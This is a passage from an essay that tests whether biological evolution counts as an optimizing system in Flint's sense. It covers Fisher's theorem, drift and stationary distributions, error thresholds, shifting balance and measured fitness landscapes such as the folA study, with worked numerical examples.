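Types that grow faster than average gain share. If the growth rates are constant, it follows that

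*df̄/dt = Σ pᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²,*

which is the variance in fitness. A variance is never negative, so mean fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit.

This looks like the geneticist Ronald Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection", according to which fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. But growth rates are usually not constant, so mean fitness changes both because shares change and because the growth rates themselves change. Baez shows that the variance equals only the part due to changing shares. The theorem therefore does not prove that evolution always improves populations, though many people have read it that way.

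Suppose half of a population grows at a rate of 3 per year and half at a rate of 1. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection is raising mean fitness by 1 per year. If crowding is also lowering both rates by 1 per year, mean fitness does not change. The theorem still holds, but it describes only the change that selection causes directly.

Fisher seems to have meant it this way. According to *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009), he deliberately left out changes in the average effects of genes because he did not regard selection as their direct cause. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) quotes Fisher's protest that he had never written about mean fitness and its relationships. The geneticist Sewall Wright, not Fisher, pictured populations climbing a surface of mean fitness. So the theorem doesn't give evolution a target, and we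 can't use it to show that a basin exists.

Mutation can also make mean fitness fall. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), whose equations apply to any population of reproducing types, concludes that mean fitness is guaranteed to rise only if mutation rates are very low. For example, two types might have fitnesses of 1 and 0.9, with 1% of each type's offspring mutating into the other. If the population starts with only the fitter type, its mean fitness falls from 1 to about 0.991 as mutation keeps producing the less fit type.

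But in this example mutation widens the basin. Without mutation, a population can only reach the best type it already contains, whereas with mutation even a population made up entirely of the less fit type ends at the same mix, with a mean fitness of 0.991. That mix is an attractor, although mean fitness is not a Lyapunov function.

### Explanations that leave out the starting point

A biologist who finds that 1/3 of the copies of a gene are A, and knows that the fitnesses are 0.8, 1 and 0.9, can explain that frequency without knowing how common A was a thousand generations ago. The philosopher Elliott Sober (1983) named this kind of explanation in *Equilibrium explanation*. An equilibrium explanation shows that the outcome would have come about from any of a wide range of starting points.

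The standard case is Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* sets it out step by step. Suppose a population has 100 females, 300 males and 600 young. Every young animal has one mother and one father, so females average six young each and males average two. Parents with an inherited tendency to produce daughters therefore have more grandchildren than other parents do, and the tendency spreads. As the numbers even out, its advantage disappears. The same reasoning works in reverse if males are scarce, so the population approaches equal numbers from either side.

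An equilibrium explanation is in effect a claim about the width of a basin. It works for the mice that settle at 1/3 but not for those with a boundary at 1/2, because we can't explain why they are all AA without knowing which side of the boundary they started on. It also assumes that the rule stayed the same for long enough and, for the sex ratio, that parents differ in their tendency to have daughters and that mating is random.

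The sex ratio also shows that an attractor need not be good for the population. If one male can father the young of several females, 300 females and 100 males will produce more young than 200 of each. Selection still leads to equal numbers, because a parent's success depends on how its own sons and daughters do compared with everyone else's.

### Two genes at once

With two genes, selection can lower mean fitness from one generation to the next, even if every genotype has a constant fitness and there is no mutation. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists this among three results that Patrick Moran proved in 1964. The other two are that mean fitness depends on more than how common each variant is, and that the states in which the population stops changing are not, in general, the high points of mean fitness.

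For example, suppose one gene has variants A and a, and the other has B and b. Mice that are AABB, AaBb or aabb have a fitness of 1, and all others have 0.8. At first, half of the chromosomes carry AB and the other half ab, so every mouse is one of the three fitter kinds and mean fitness is 1. But when a mouse makes eggs or sperm, its two chromosomes exchange pieces (recombination). If a fifth of the eggs and sperm of AaBb mice carry the new combinations Ab or aB, then 18.5% of the next generation are of less fit kinds and mean fitness falls to 0.963, although each variant's share is still exactly one half.

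Recombination and epistasis, the dependence of one gene's effect on another, can together keep a population from reaching an equilibrium. Selection builds up good combinations of variants, and recombination breaks them apart. Bürger reports that if selection and recombination are of similar strength, the population can settle into an endless cycle. Ethan Akin proved this for a model in continuous time, and *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) presents the case of two genes with two variants each as the simplest example.

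Without epistasis, mean fitness is a Lyapunov function again. If selection is much weaker than recombination, populations with any number of genes converge to an equilibrium, apart from some exceptional cases. Chakraborty and Chakraborty (2023), in *Selection-recombination-mutation dynamics*, found that with weak selection and weak mutation, two genes behave much like a hill-climbing system if they mutate independently, but may oscillate indefinitely if they don't. Moran's results therefore refute the claim that selection always raises mean fitness, but they are compatible with an attractor in many realistic cases.

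### Attractors that split a population

Models with a fixed list of variants can't represent the evolution of something new. Adaptive dynamics, a branch of theory from the 1990s, instead follows a trait such as beak size over a long series of small mutations. It assumes that the existing population, the residents, reaches its normal size before the next mutant appears. The mutant's invasion fitness is its growth rate while it is rare among the residents. If this rate is positive, the mutant can spread and replace them, and the trait moves one step.

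A trait value is convergence stable if populations with nearby values evolve toward it in such steps. It resists invasion if no slightly different mutant can spread once the population has that value. A trait value can have either property without the other.

Doebeli and Ispolatov (2017), in *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces*, use this formula for the invasion fitness of a mutant y among residents x:

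*f = 1 − α(x, y) K(x) / K(y).*

K is the number of individuals of a given type that the environment can support. The factor α measures how strongly residents compete with the mutant. It is 1 if the two types are identical and smaller if they eat different food.

Suppose a population of birds eats seeds, K is a bell curve with its peak at beak size 0 (on an arbitrary scale) and a width of 2, and α is a bell curve with a width of 1. If the residents have size 1, a mutant with size 0.9 has an invasion fitness of about +0.03, and a mutant with size 1.1 has about −0.02. The population therefore evolves toward 0, and would do so from either side. Once it gets there, mutants with sizes of 0.5 and −0.5 both have an invasion fitness of about +0.09. Seeds of the middle size are the most plentiful, but every resident competes for them, so a bird with a different beak has less competition. The population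 splits into one group with smaller beaks and another with larger ones.

Theorists call such a place a branching point. It is an attractor for the evolving trait but also a fitness minimum, because every nearby type does better than the residents. If competition extends more widely, with α of width 3, the same mutants have an invasion fitness of about −0.02, and the population stays at 0 without splitting.

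Whether the population meets Flint's definition depends on the variable we track. The population reaches the target "all birds have beaks of size 0" and then leaves it. In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, it achieves the target but does not fix it. If the groups move apart symmetrically, the average beak size stays at 0, so a biologist who tracked only the average would conclude that the population had settled, even though no bird has a beak of that size any more.

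### When evolution maximizes something

Mean fitness is an unreliable guide, so we can ask whether evolution maximizes anything else. In *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996) worked out exactly when it does for models of this kind. They define an optimization principle as a function of the trait that evolution maximizes under any constraints on the trait. Such a function exists if and only if traits act "one-dimensionally", meaning that we can give each type a single score such that a higher score helps a type grow in every environment the evolving population can produce.

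They prove that this is equivalent to being able to sum up the environment's quality in one number, where a higher number is always better for every type. Evolution then makes that number as low as possible. They call this a pessimization principle and show that one exists exactly when an optimization principle does.

One of their examples is a bird population with a limited number of nest sites. There are 100 sites for breeding birds, each breeding bird has three young, and half of all birds survive the winter. In spring there are 0.5 × 100 × (1 + 3) = 200 birds, so each has a one in two chance of a site. Birds without one die or leave. A mutant with four young increases by a factor of 5/4 each year and takes over. There are then 250 birds in spring, and each has only a 40% chance of a site. Evolution has maximized the number of young and minimized the chance of finding a site. The population's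 growth rate is zero before and after the mutant takes over, because its numbers are steady.

This is a problem for fitness targets, because if we measure fitness by how fast a population is actually growing, the birds have made no progress. We need to compare the types in the same environment instead, and Metz and colleagues showed when all such comparisons agree on which type is better.

When they do agree, there is also a basin. Metz and colleagues show that if the score has a single best value, a substantial range of starting traits leads to it, and often all of them do, for instance if the score has no lower peaks where the population could get stuck. This is the closest theory comes to a general proof that evolution optimizes in Flint's sense.

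What evolution maximizes still depends on how crowding affects the organism. Biologists often assume that it is either the population's growth rate or the number of offspring in a lifetime. Evolution maximizes the growth rate if crowding raises everyone's risk of death equally, and lifetime offspring if crowding and the trait affect separate stages of life. Metz and colleagues modeled an organism that can mature early or late, and let crowding affect it in six ways. Across the six cases, evolution maximized three different quantities, and the predictions about how the age of maturity would vary with the adult death rate were radically different.

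They call having such a principle "a rather special property" and suspect that it turns up so often in the literature because theorists build their models that way. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) also concluded, in *When does evolution optimize?*, that pure optimization works only if the feedback between a population and its environment is particularly simple. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) cite several works showing that evolution rarely optimizes.

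The condition fails for the branching birds. With an optimization principle, the best type couldn't lose to its neighbours, so no population would split after reaching it. Kisdi and Geritz (2016) explain that the number of ways a population affects its own environment limits how many types can coexist at equilibrium. With only one such way, a single type remains. The birds' branching point still attracts populations from both sides, so evolution can have an attractor without maximizing anything.

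### Cycles and chaos

The simplest case with no optimization principle is the game of rock, paper, scissors. Return to the three types of mice that can't be ranked, because B displaces A, C displaces B and A displaces C. Let a, b and c be their shares of the population, and let their fitnesses be

*A: 1 + 0.1(c − b), B: 1 + 0.1(a − c), C: 1 + 0.1(b − a).*

When A, B and C have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, their fitnesses are 0.99, 1.03 and 0.98, so B spreads. Once B is common, C spreads, and then A. Mean fitness is always exactly 1, because each gain by one type is matched by another's loss. We can also derive from Baez's replicator equation that the product a × b × c never changes. The population therefore travels around a closed loop, and a disturbance generally moves it to another loop, where it stays.

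If the model is changed slightly so that a win raises a type's fitness more than a loss lowers it, the population spirals inward toward an equal mix of the three types, which is an attractor. If a loss has the larger effect, the population spirals outward, and each type in turn comes closer to disappearing.

Evolution can follow paths more complicated than cycles when many traits evolve together. Ispolatov and Doebeli (2013), in *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution*, modelled a species in which competition between individuals depends on up to 200 traits. For each number of traits, they generated 50 random sets of interactions between the traits, started the population at random points and calculated its path. They counted a path as chaotic if tiny differences in the starting point grew exponentially. Chaos appeared in a significant fraction of cases at about 15 traits, was the most common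 outcome from about 35, and was nearly universal above 75. If the traits did not interact, the population always reached an equilibrium.

With few traits, evolution usually reaches an equilibrium. In a simpler version of the model, Doebeli and Ispolatov found that a single species did so in about 85% of cases with two traits, 81% with three and 74% with four.

It is unclear which of these numbers applies to real organisms. Ispolatov and Doebeli argue that even bacteria have metabolisms complex enough for many traits to affect competition, but acknowledge that direct evidence is scarce. The random interactions in their model also connect every trait to every other. If real traits mostly interact in small groups, evolution may be much less chaotic than in the model with 75 traits.

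Diversity may also stabilize evolution. Doebeli and Ispolatov let their populations split into several species and found that evolution often failed to settle at intermediate numbers of species, but tended to settle again once the community was full. By then most niches are occupied, so no species can change much. The attractor then belongs to the whole community, and a biologist who followed one lineage through the earlier stages would see no sign of it.

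Whether a cycle counts as optimization under Flint's definition depends on what happens after a disturbance. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint allows the target set to be a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system goes around indefinitely, and gives a satellite in orbit as an example. This conflicts with the essay's conclusion that a satellite is not an optimizing system. The conclusion is right, because a limit cycle in the mathematical sense draws in nearby paths and an orbit does not. The mice with the constant product fail for the same reason. The stable cycles that Akin found with two genes pass if the target is the whole loop rather than any single state on it. After a disturbance, the population returns to the same loop, though it reaches each point at a different time. It is then an optimizing system even though nothing needs to improve as it goes around the loop.

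The same reasoning applies to chaos. Some of the chaotic paths that Ispolatov and Doebeli found stay on a "strange attractor", which occupies only part of the range of possible traits. A population that returns to this part after a disturbance satisfies the definition, although nobody could predict its traits far in advance. But with more than about 15 traits, most chaotic paths eventually visit nearly every feasible combination of traits. The smallest target that such a population reliably stays in is then almost as large as the set of viable starting points. The population is therefore an extremely weak optimizing system, like the universe drifting toward disorder, even though a fitter mutant replaces the residents at every step.

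## Theory with chance: what genetic drift does to the attractor

The models in the previous section leave out genetic drift, which affects every finite population. Drift never stops, so such a population may not have an attractor.

### How often a mutation takes over

Suppose one mouse in a population of N is born with a new mutation. The mutation makes up 1/(2N) of the copies of its gene. Its share eventually either falls to zero or reaches 1, and in the second case geneticists say that the mutation has become fixed. Kimura (1962), in *On the probability of fixation of mutant genes in a population*, gives the probability of fixation as

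*u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).*

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and s is the advantage each copy of the mutation gives its bearer, which is negative if the mutation is harmful. If s is 0.01, a mouse with one copy leaves on average 1% more young than a mouse with none. N is the number of breeding individuals. In real populations a few males may father most of the young, so biologists replace N with the effective population size, the size of an idealized population that would show the same amount of drift. It is usually smaller than the head count.

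As s approaches zero, u approaches 1/(2N), the probability for a neutral mutation. In a population of 100, a slightly harmful mutation with s = −0.001 has a 0.41% chance of fixation, compared with 0.5% for a neutral mutation, or about 81% of the neutral rate. At N = 1,000, it becomes fixed at 7.5% of the neutral rate. At N = 10,000, the ratio is less than one part in a thousand trillion, so the harmful mutation almost never becomes fixed. The effect of selection relative to drift depends on the product 4Ns. When the absolute value of 4Ns is well below 1, selection hardly affects the mutation's fate.

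Drift also removes beneficial mutations. In a large population, a new mutation with a small advantage s has a fixation probability u of about 2s, so one with a 1% advantage disappears about 98% of the time. The population can still acquire it if the same mutation keeps arising, but it reaches a fitter state less directly than in the models without chance.

Kimura also let the advantage vary at random from one generation to the next. This noise comes from the environment and remains even in an infinitely large population. In such a population, a variant that starts at 1% of gene copies, and whose average advantage is a tenth of the variance in its advantage, has about a 3% chance of taking over. It would be certain to take over if the advantage were constant.

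### A distribution in place of a resting point

Suppose a gene has two versions, and each copy of the better one gives an advantage of s = 0.001. Mutation turns each version into the other at the same rate, which is low enough that nearly all mice have the same version at any given time. By Kimura's formula, a mutation from worse to better is e^((4N − 2)s) times as likely to become fixed as a mutation from better to worse. That factor is about 1.5 in a population of N = 100 and 55 in one of N = 1,000. In the long run, the smaller population therefore has the better version about 60% of the time and the larger one about 98% of the time.

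Neither population keeps one version forever, but the probability that it has the better version settles at 60% in one population and 98% in the other, regardless of which version each began with. Such a set of unchanging probabilities is called a stationary distribution.

Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, give the general formula for a gene with any number of possible genotypes:

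*probability of genotype g = π₀(g) × f(g)^ν / Z.*

The first factor, π₀(g), is the probability that the population would have genotype g if mutation and drift acted without selection. f(g) is the fitness of g, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent ν measures how strong selection is relative to drift.

The value of ν depends on how the model represents reproduction. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, derived such a distribution for a family of models that includes the Moran model. In that model, one individual at a time reproduces and another dies, and ν is exactly N − 1. In the Wright–Fisher model, where a new generation replaces the whole population at once, ν is approximately 2(N − 1). Both values are for organisms with one copy of each gene. Mice have two, so N mice carry 2N copies, and replacing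 N with 2N in the Wright–Fisher formula gives the exponent 4N − 2 in the example above.

The formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which gives the probability that a system of particles is in each of its possible states at a given temperature. High fitness corresponds to low energy, and a large population to a low temperature. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* objects to identifying population size with inverse temperature in general, because the two are interchangeable only while the environment's properties stay fixed. The objection doesn't affect the distribution in a constant environment, but we can't assume that the distribution will keep its shape after a rule perturbation.

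The stretch of ten DNA letters from earlier sections illustrates the distribution. Suppose each position has one right letter, every wrong letter multiplies fitness by 0.99, and all mutations are equally common. In the Moran model with N = 1,001, the population has the single best sequence more than 99.8% of the time. With N = 101, it has that sequence only about 0.06% of the time and averages 4.8 right letters, compared with 2.5 by pure chance.

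The best sequence is still the most probable single sequence in the smaller population. But the 61,236 sequences with exactly five right letters are together about 400 times as probable as the best one. Selection favours the best sequence, while mutation and drift favour the most numerous kind.

### Free fitness

Yoh Iwasa combined these two tendencies into one quantity in *Free fitness that always increases in evolution* (1988). Free fitness is the average of an index, often the logarithm of mean fitness, plus an entropy term, which measures how widely the probability is spread over states. The formula above divides the entropy term by ν, so entropy counts for less in large populations.

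In the ten-letter example, the free fitness of a class of sequences is the logarithm of their fitness plus 1/ν times the logarithm of the number of sequences in the class. The best sequence has a free fitness of zero. The class of sequences with five right letters has a free fitness of 0.060 when the population size N is 101 and −0.039 when N is 1,001, so it exceeds the best sequence only in the smaller population.

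Iwasa proved that free fitness never falls and is highest at the stationary distribution. This makes it a Lyapunov function for the probability distribution, not for any one population. If a thousand islands each have a population of 101 and all start with the best sequence, average fitness across the islands falls as the populations accumulate wrong letters. Free fitness still rises, because the increase in variety among the islands outweighs the loss of fitness.

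The proof covers any process in which the next state depends only on the present one and chance, provided every state has a positive probability in the long run. One of Iwasa's examples is ecological succession, such as the return of forest to an abandoned field. Without selection, free fitness still rises, but only because entropy does. So the existence of free fitness doesn't show that evolution is heading for a narrow target.

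Free fitness also affects which traits a population is likely to have. According to *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), one can calculate the probability of a trait by multiplying a fitness factor by the number of genotypes that produce the trait. Suppose one kind of fur has a 0.1% fitness advantage, but a thousand times as many genotypes produce the other kind. If the fitness factor is e^(2Ns), where N is the effective population size and s is the fitness advantage, then the advantage multiplies the fitter fur's relative probability by about 7 when N is 1,000, and the less fit fur is still far more probable. When N is 10,000, the advantage multiplies it by almost 500 million, which makes the fitter fur far more probable.

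### In what sense a distribution is a target

Krakovna and Kumar's distinction between achieving and fixing a property is unhelpful here. If mutation can eventually turn any genotype into any other, a population of constant size will sooner or later reach every genotype, including the worst. It therefore achieves every target and fixes none, apart from the set of all genotypes.

A better test is to find the smallest set of genotypes in which the population spends a chosen share of its time, say 98%. In the ten-letter example with N = 1,001, one sequence out of 1,048,576 is enough. With N = 101, the set must include almost every sequence with two or more right letters, which is about three quarters of all sequences. Every sequence is in the basin in both cases, but the larger population is a strong optimizing system, while the smaller one barely counts as an optimizing system.

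This test does not measure how quickly a population approaches its stationary distribution. The approach may take so long that the starting point matters for the whole history of the species, so the time horizon has to be part of the claim.

Sella and Hirsh also found that beneficial and harmful mutations become fixed equally often once the distribution is stationary. This contradicts the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution, which holds that a large share of the mutations that become fixed are slightly harmful. In the example with two versions of a gene, the result follows because the population can't switch to the better version twice without switching back in between. Biologists who watched such a population would see no net improvement even though selection was holding it near high fitness, so a lack of improvement isn't evidence against an attractor.

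The simple formula requires detailed balance, meaning that populations move between any two states equally often in each direction. De Vladar and Barton (2011) write in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* that detailed balance generally fails when a gene has more than two variants, when recombination or migration is about as strong as selection, or when fitness depends on how common a type is. A stationary distribution may still exist, but it no longer follows from a fitness landscape. Manhart and colleagues describe a case with three types in which the population tends to climb from the worst to the best and then fall straight back to the worst.

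Mutations must also be rare enough that each one disappears or becomes fixed before the next arises. McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling evolution using the probability of fixation*, give a strict rule of thumb for organisms with two copies of each gene: 8N²u must be much less than 1, where u now stands for the mutation rate of the gene. For ten letters that each mutate once in 100 million generations, 8N²u is 0.008 when N is 100 but 80 when N is 10,000. The theory is therefore least secure for large populations, where it predicts the narrowest targets.

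Simulations suggest that the strict rule is too cautious in some cases. Wilke and Drummond, in *Population genetics of translational robustness*, simulated a gene whose protein sometimes misfolds because the cell makes errors when building it. They required only that the population size times the mutation rate be much less than 1, and Sella and Hirsh's theory generally agreed well with the simulations. The theory was less accurate in populations of 1,000, where that product was 1.

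Wilke and Drummond also found that fitness was close to its maximum when the cell made very little of the protein or a great deal of it, and lower in between. Misfolding barely reduces fitness when there is little protein. When there is a great deal, harmful mutations reduce fitness so much that selection removes them. Drift reduces fitness most at intermediate levels, where mutations are harmful enough to matter but not enough for selection to remove them reliably.

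### The drift barrier and Muller's ratchet

The same reasoning implies a limit on how good any trait can become. As a trait improves, further improvements usually add less to fitness, and eventually the benefit is so small that they spread no more reliably than neutral changes. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier and has applied the idea to how accurately organisms copy their DNA.

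Suppose a bacterium acquires a harmful mutation once in every 1,000 divisions. A copying enzyme that makes 10% fewer errors would prevent one such mutation in every 10,000 divisions and give its lineage a long-term advantage of about 0.01%. Selection can favour this enzyme in a population of a million but hardly at all in a population of 1,000. If the error rate were already a hundred times lower, selection could barely favour the same 10% improvement even in the population of a million.

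Lynch's hypothesis predicts that species with smaller effective populations will have higher mutation rates. The bacterium *E. coli* has about 2 mutations per 10 billion DNA letters per generation, while humans have about 100. The effective population of *E. coli* is thousands of times larger than ours, so the difference is in the predicted direction.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. A human generation involves many rounds of DNA copying, while a bacterial generation involves only one. Biologists also usually estimate effective population size by dividing a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate, so overestimating the mutation rate makes them underestimate the population size. But the theoretical argument for some such barrier is strong. If it is right, the realistic fitness target is a zone below the peak, and the zone is wider for smaller populations.

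A population may also fail to stay in that zone. In asexual organisms, offspring inherit all their parent's harmful mutations and sometimes add new ones. Suppose each individual acquires U new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation lowers fitness by a proportion s. In a very large population, the share of individuals with no harmful mutations settles at e^(−U/s).

If U is 0.1 and s is 0.05, about 1,350 individuals out of 10,000 are free of harmful mutations. If s is only 0.01, the expected number is less than one. Chance soon eliminates this class, and without sex, only a rare reverse mutation could bring it back. The individuals with one harmful mutation are then the fittest in the population, until chance eliminates them too. This process is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. Sex can restore the lost class, because recombination between two parents with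 different mutations can produce offspring with fewer mutations than either parent has.

If fitness falls so far that the population begins to shrink, drift becomes stronger and the ratchet turns faster. Biologists call this feedback mutational meltdown, and it ends in extinction. The stationary distributions above leave it out because they apply only to populations whose size doesn't depend on fitness. A population in meltdown has left its basin in Flint's sense without any outside perturbation.

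### The error threshold and flat peaks

A high mutation rate can destroy a genotype target even in an infinitely large population. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed this in the 1970s with a model of self-copying molecules. One "master" sequence copies itself σ times as fast as all other sequences, which are equally fit. If the sequence has L letters and each letter has a probability μ of being miscopied, a fraction (1 − μ)^L of copies are perfect. The master sequence persists only if

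*σ(1 − μ)^L > 1.*

Suppose the master copies itself twice as fast as the others and the error rate is 1% per letter. At a length of 50 letters, the master makes up about 21% of the population. At 69 letters it disappears, although it still copies twice as fast as any rival. Beyond this limit, called the error threshold, the population spreads over the possible sequences and has no tendency to return to the master.

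The sharp threshold depends on Eigen's landscape, which has one peak on an otherwise flat plain. If each wrong letter instead reduces fitness by the same proportion, as in the ten-letter example, each position settles at its own balance between selection and mutation. The share of right letters then declines gradually as the mutation rate rises. De Vladar and Barton also report that recombination can relax the limit. Without sex, selection can maintain at most about 1/μ genes, where μ now stands for the mutation rate per gene, but with free recombination the limit can be as high as 1/μ². At a mutation rate of one in 1,000, these limits are about a thousand genes and a million genes.

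The mutation rate can change which peak a population settles on, even when it is well below the rate at which the population can't stay on any peak. Suppose type A leaves 10 offspring, but 60% of them have mutations that kill them before they breed. Type B leaves only 8, but most mutations to its genotype are harmless, so 80% of its offspring survive. A has 4 surviving offspring and B has 6.4, so B takes over. If the mutation rate were ten times lower, A would have about 9.1 and B about 7.8, so A would take over instead.

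When mutation rates are high, the target of selection is better described as a region where lineages do well after counting the effects of their mutations than as the highest fitness peak. That region may be a low, broad plateau. This is selection for mutational robustness, sometimes called "survival of the flattest". McCandlish and Stoltzfus list it among the phenomena that models based on the probability of fixation leave out, because it depends on many different mutants being present at once.

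### Buffering and the decay of traits

In *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, Frank (2007) argues that when organisms resist disturbance better, evolution often becomes worse at optimizing their individual traits. If one trait protects an organism from the consequences of another trait's failures, selection on the protected trait weakens, and that trait tends to use fewer resources and perform less well.

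Frank's main example is a receptor, a molecule on a cell that should respond to one kind of signalling molecule and ignore others. It can avoid false signals in two ways. It can discriminate better, so that wrong molecules fall off sooner, or it can wait longer before it responds, so that more of them have fallen off by then. Discrimination is the direct trait and waiting is the buffer. Fitness is

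*w = e^(−cδ) × e^(−τ) × (1 − b e^(−(1 + δ)τ)),*

where δ is the ability to discriminate, c is its cost, τ is the delay and b is the harm from false signals. The middle factor is the cost of waiting, since the right molecules may fall off as well.

When c is 0.1 and b is 1, the best values are about 3.0 for discrimination and 0.40 for the delay. If the harm from false signals rises tenfold and the delay can't change, the best level of discrimination rises to about 8.8. If both traits can evolve, the delay rises to 0.66 and discrimination only to about 5.6. Fitness is about 15% higher when both traits can evolve, even though the receptor discriminates less well.

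So buffering hinders evolution toward the trait target "a receptor that discriminates well" but helps it toward the fitness target. Frank describes the loss of discrimination as maladaptation but acknowledges that overall performance may improve. He uses the analogy of glasses, which could cause natural eyesight to deteriorate over many generations while people who wear them still see well.

According to Frank, the protected trait decays for two reasons. Selection favours versions of it that use fewer resources, and harmful mutations accumulate because they now do less damage. The second effect can be large. By Kimura's formula, a mutation with s = −0.001 in a population of 1,000 becomes fixed at 7.5% of the neutral rate, but at 81% if buffering reduces the harm tenfold. Frank still expects the first effect to matter more in most cases, because mutation is usually a weak force.

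### Drift between basins

Drift can also help a population reach higher fitness. Selection alone never takes a population across a valley in the fitness landscape, so a population on a low peak stays there. In 1932 Sewall Wright argued that a species therefore needs a way to explore beyond its present peak. As *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution* quotes him, "To evolve, the species must not be under strict control of natural selection."

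Wright's answer was the shifting balance theory, which has three phases. In a species divided into many small, partly isolated populations, drift first carries one population across a valley. Selection then takes that population up the higher peak on the other side. Finally, because that population is fitter, it sends out more migrants than the others, and these carry its genes to the rest of the species.

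The first phase is plausible if the populations are small and the valley is shallow. De Vladar and Barton explain that, under Wright's formula for the stationary distribution, the probability of a state is proportional to its mean fitness raised to the power 2N, apart from the effects of mutation. Populations cross a valley at a rate proportional to the probability of finding them at its lowest crossing point.

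In the earlier mouse example, the fitnesses are 1 for AA, 0.9 for Aa and 0.95 for aa, and the boundary between the two basins is at an A share of 1/3, where mean fitness is about 0.933. A population of 50 is about 17% as likely to be at the boundary as at the lower peak, where all mice are aa, but only 0.1% as likely to be at the boundary as at the higher peak. Drift therefore moves populations out of the worse basin roughly 170 times as readily as out of the better one. In a population of 1,000, the 17% falls to less than one part in a thousand trillion, so the population effectively stays in the basin it is in.

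In *Efficient Search and Responsiveness Trade-offs in a Markov Chain Model of Evolution*, Menezes and Kabamba found another disadvantage of strict selection. In their model, a parent competes with its single offspring, and the offspring's odds of winning are the ratio of its fitness to the parent's, raised to some power. A higher power concentrates the process on fitter states, but if the power is too high, the process responds poorly to a rule perturbation such as a change in the environment.

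The main objection to Wright's theory concerns how often all three phases would work together. In the *Critique*, Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli concluded in 1997 that drift can move populations between peaks under some conditions, but that Wright's theory explains few observations better than ordinary selection in large populations does. They regarded the third phase as especially difficult. In the mouse example, if fewer than about 0.4% of the animals in an aa population are new AA migrants in each generation, selection keeps A rare there, because most copies of A end up in the unfit Aa mice. So migration has to be weak enough for the populations to drift apart, but strong enough for the better type to spread.

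Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight replied that many species live in small, partly isolated populations and that interactions between genes are common, so the conditions Wright had in mind are not unusual. They had also raised the productivity of flour beetles in the laboratory by letting the most productive populations send out migrants. This supports the third phase, but it doesn't establish that drift moved any beetle population across a valley. The critics probably have the better case about how most adaptations arose. But where Wright's process occurs, the species has a wider basin for high fitness than any of its populations would have alone.

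## Measured fitness landscapes and the size of their basins

The landscapes in the last two sections were invented. Sewall Wright expected real ones to have innumerable peaks, many of them low, where populations would get stuck. Ronald Fisher suggested in a 1931 letter that true peaks should be very rare, according to *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (Krug and Oros, 2023). Every additional position that can mutate gives a genotype more neighbours, and it must be fitter than all of them to be a peak (*Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, 2025).

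If fitness were completely random, both would be right in a sense. A stretch of nine DNA letters has 27 neighbours, so it would have a 1 in 28 chance of being a peak, meaning fitter than all of them. Peaks would be a small share of the 262,144 possible versions, but there would still be more than 9,300 of them. Biologists can't tell from the number of peaks how often populations reach the good ones, so they have to measure real landscapes.

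*Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the first measurements, by Daniel Weinreich and colleagues in 2006. The team studied five mutations that together make an *E. coli* gene much better at protecting the bacterium from an antibiotic. They made all 32 combinations and measured the resistance each one gave. The five mutations can arise in 120 orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them. In the other 102, at least one mutation fails to increase resistance when it arises, because of epistasis.

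The ancestor needs only one uphill route to reach the five-mutation version, so it is still in the basin even though 102 routes are closed. But Weinreich's team chose that end point in advance because it was known to be highly resistant, so their result doesn't show how many other resistant versions the ancestor could have reached, or how many other starting points could have led to this one. Answering those questions requires measuring nearly every version of a stretch of DNA.

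### Nearly every version of nine letters

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues studied *folA*, the *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the bacterium needs to grow. The antibiotic trimethoprim blocks this enzyme. They edited nine neighbouring letters of the gene, which determine three of the enzyme's amino acids, and produced bacteria with almost all of the 262,144 possible versions. A backup gene kept bacteria with a broken enzyme alive until the experiment began.

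The team then grew the whole mixture for 14 hours in six parallel cultures, with enough trimethoprim to halve normal growth. They sequenced the DNA before and after to see which variants had become more common, and used this to calculate the fitness of 261,382 of them. The six cultures gave closely matching results. On their scale, the original gene has a fitness of 0, and a variant with a fitness of 1 grows about 2.7 times as fast.

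The enzyme didn't work in 93% of the variants. Papkou and colleagues removed the nonfunctional variants that had no functional neighbour and analysed the largest connected network that remained, of 135,178 variants. They found 514 peaks, of which 408 were less fit than the original gene. They classed 74 peaks as high, and these gave at least a hundred times the original gene's resistance to trimethoprim.

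A peak's basin contains every variant with at least one path to the peak on which each mutation raises fitness. One finds it by listing the peak's less fit neighbours, then the less fit neighbours of those, and so on until there are no more to add. The median basin contained 28 variants for low peaks and 93,597 variants, or 69% of the network, for high peaks.

This basin, which Srivastava and colleagues call an adaptive basin, contains the states from which a system could reach its target, whereas Flint's contains only the states from which it does. Suppose a variant is five steps from a peak, and at each step there are two equally likely uphill mutations, one of which leads away for good. The variant is in the peak's adaptive basin but has only a 1 in 32 chance of reaching the peak. Adaptive basins can overlap, so dozens of peaks can each have one that covers most of the landscape. A gradient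 basin contains only the variants that reach the peak if the population always takes the most beneficial mutation available, so gradient basins can't overlap.

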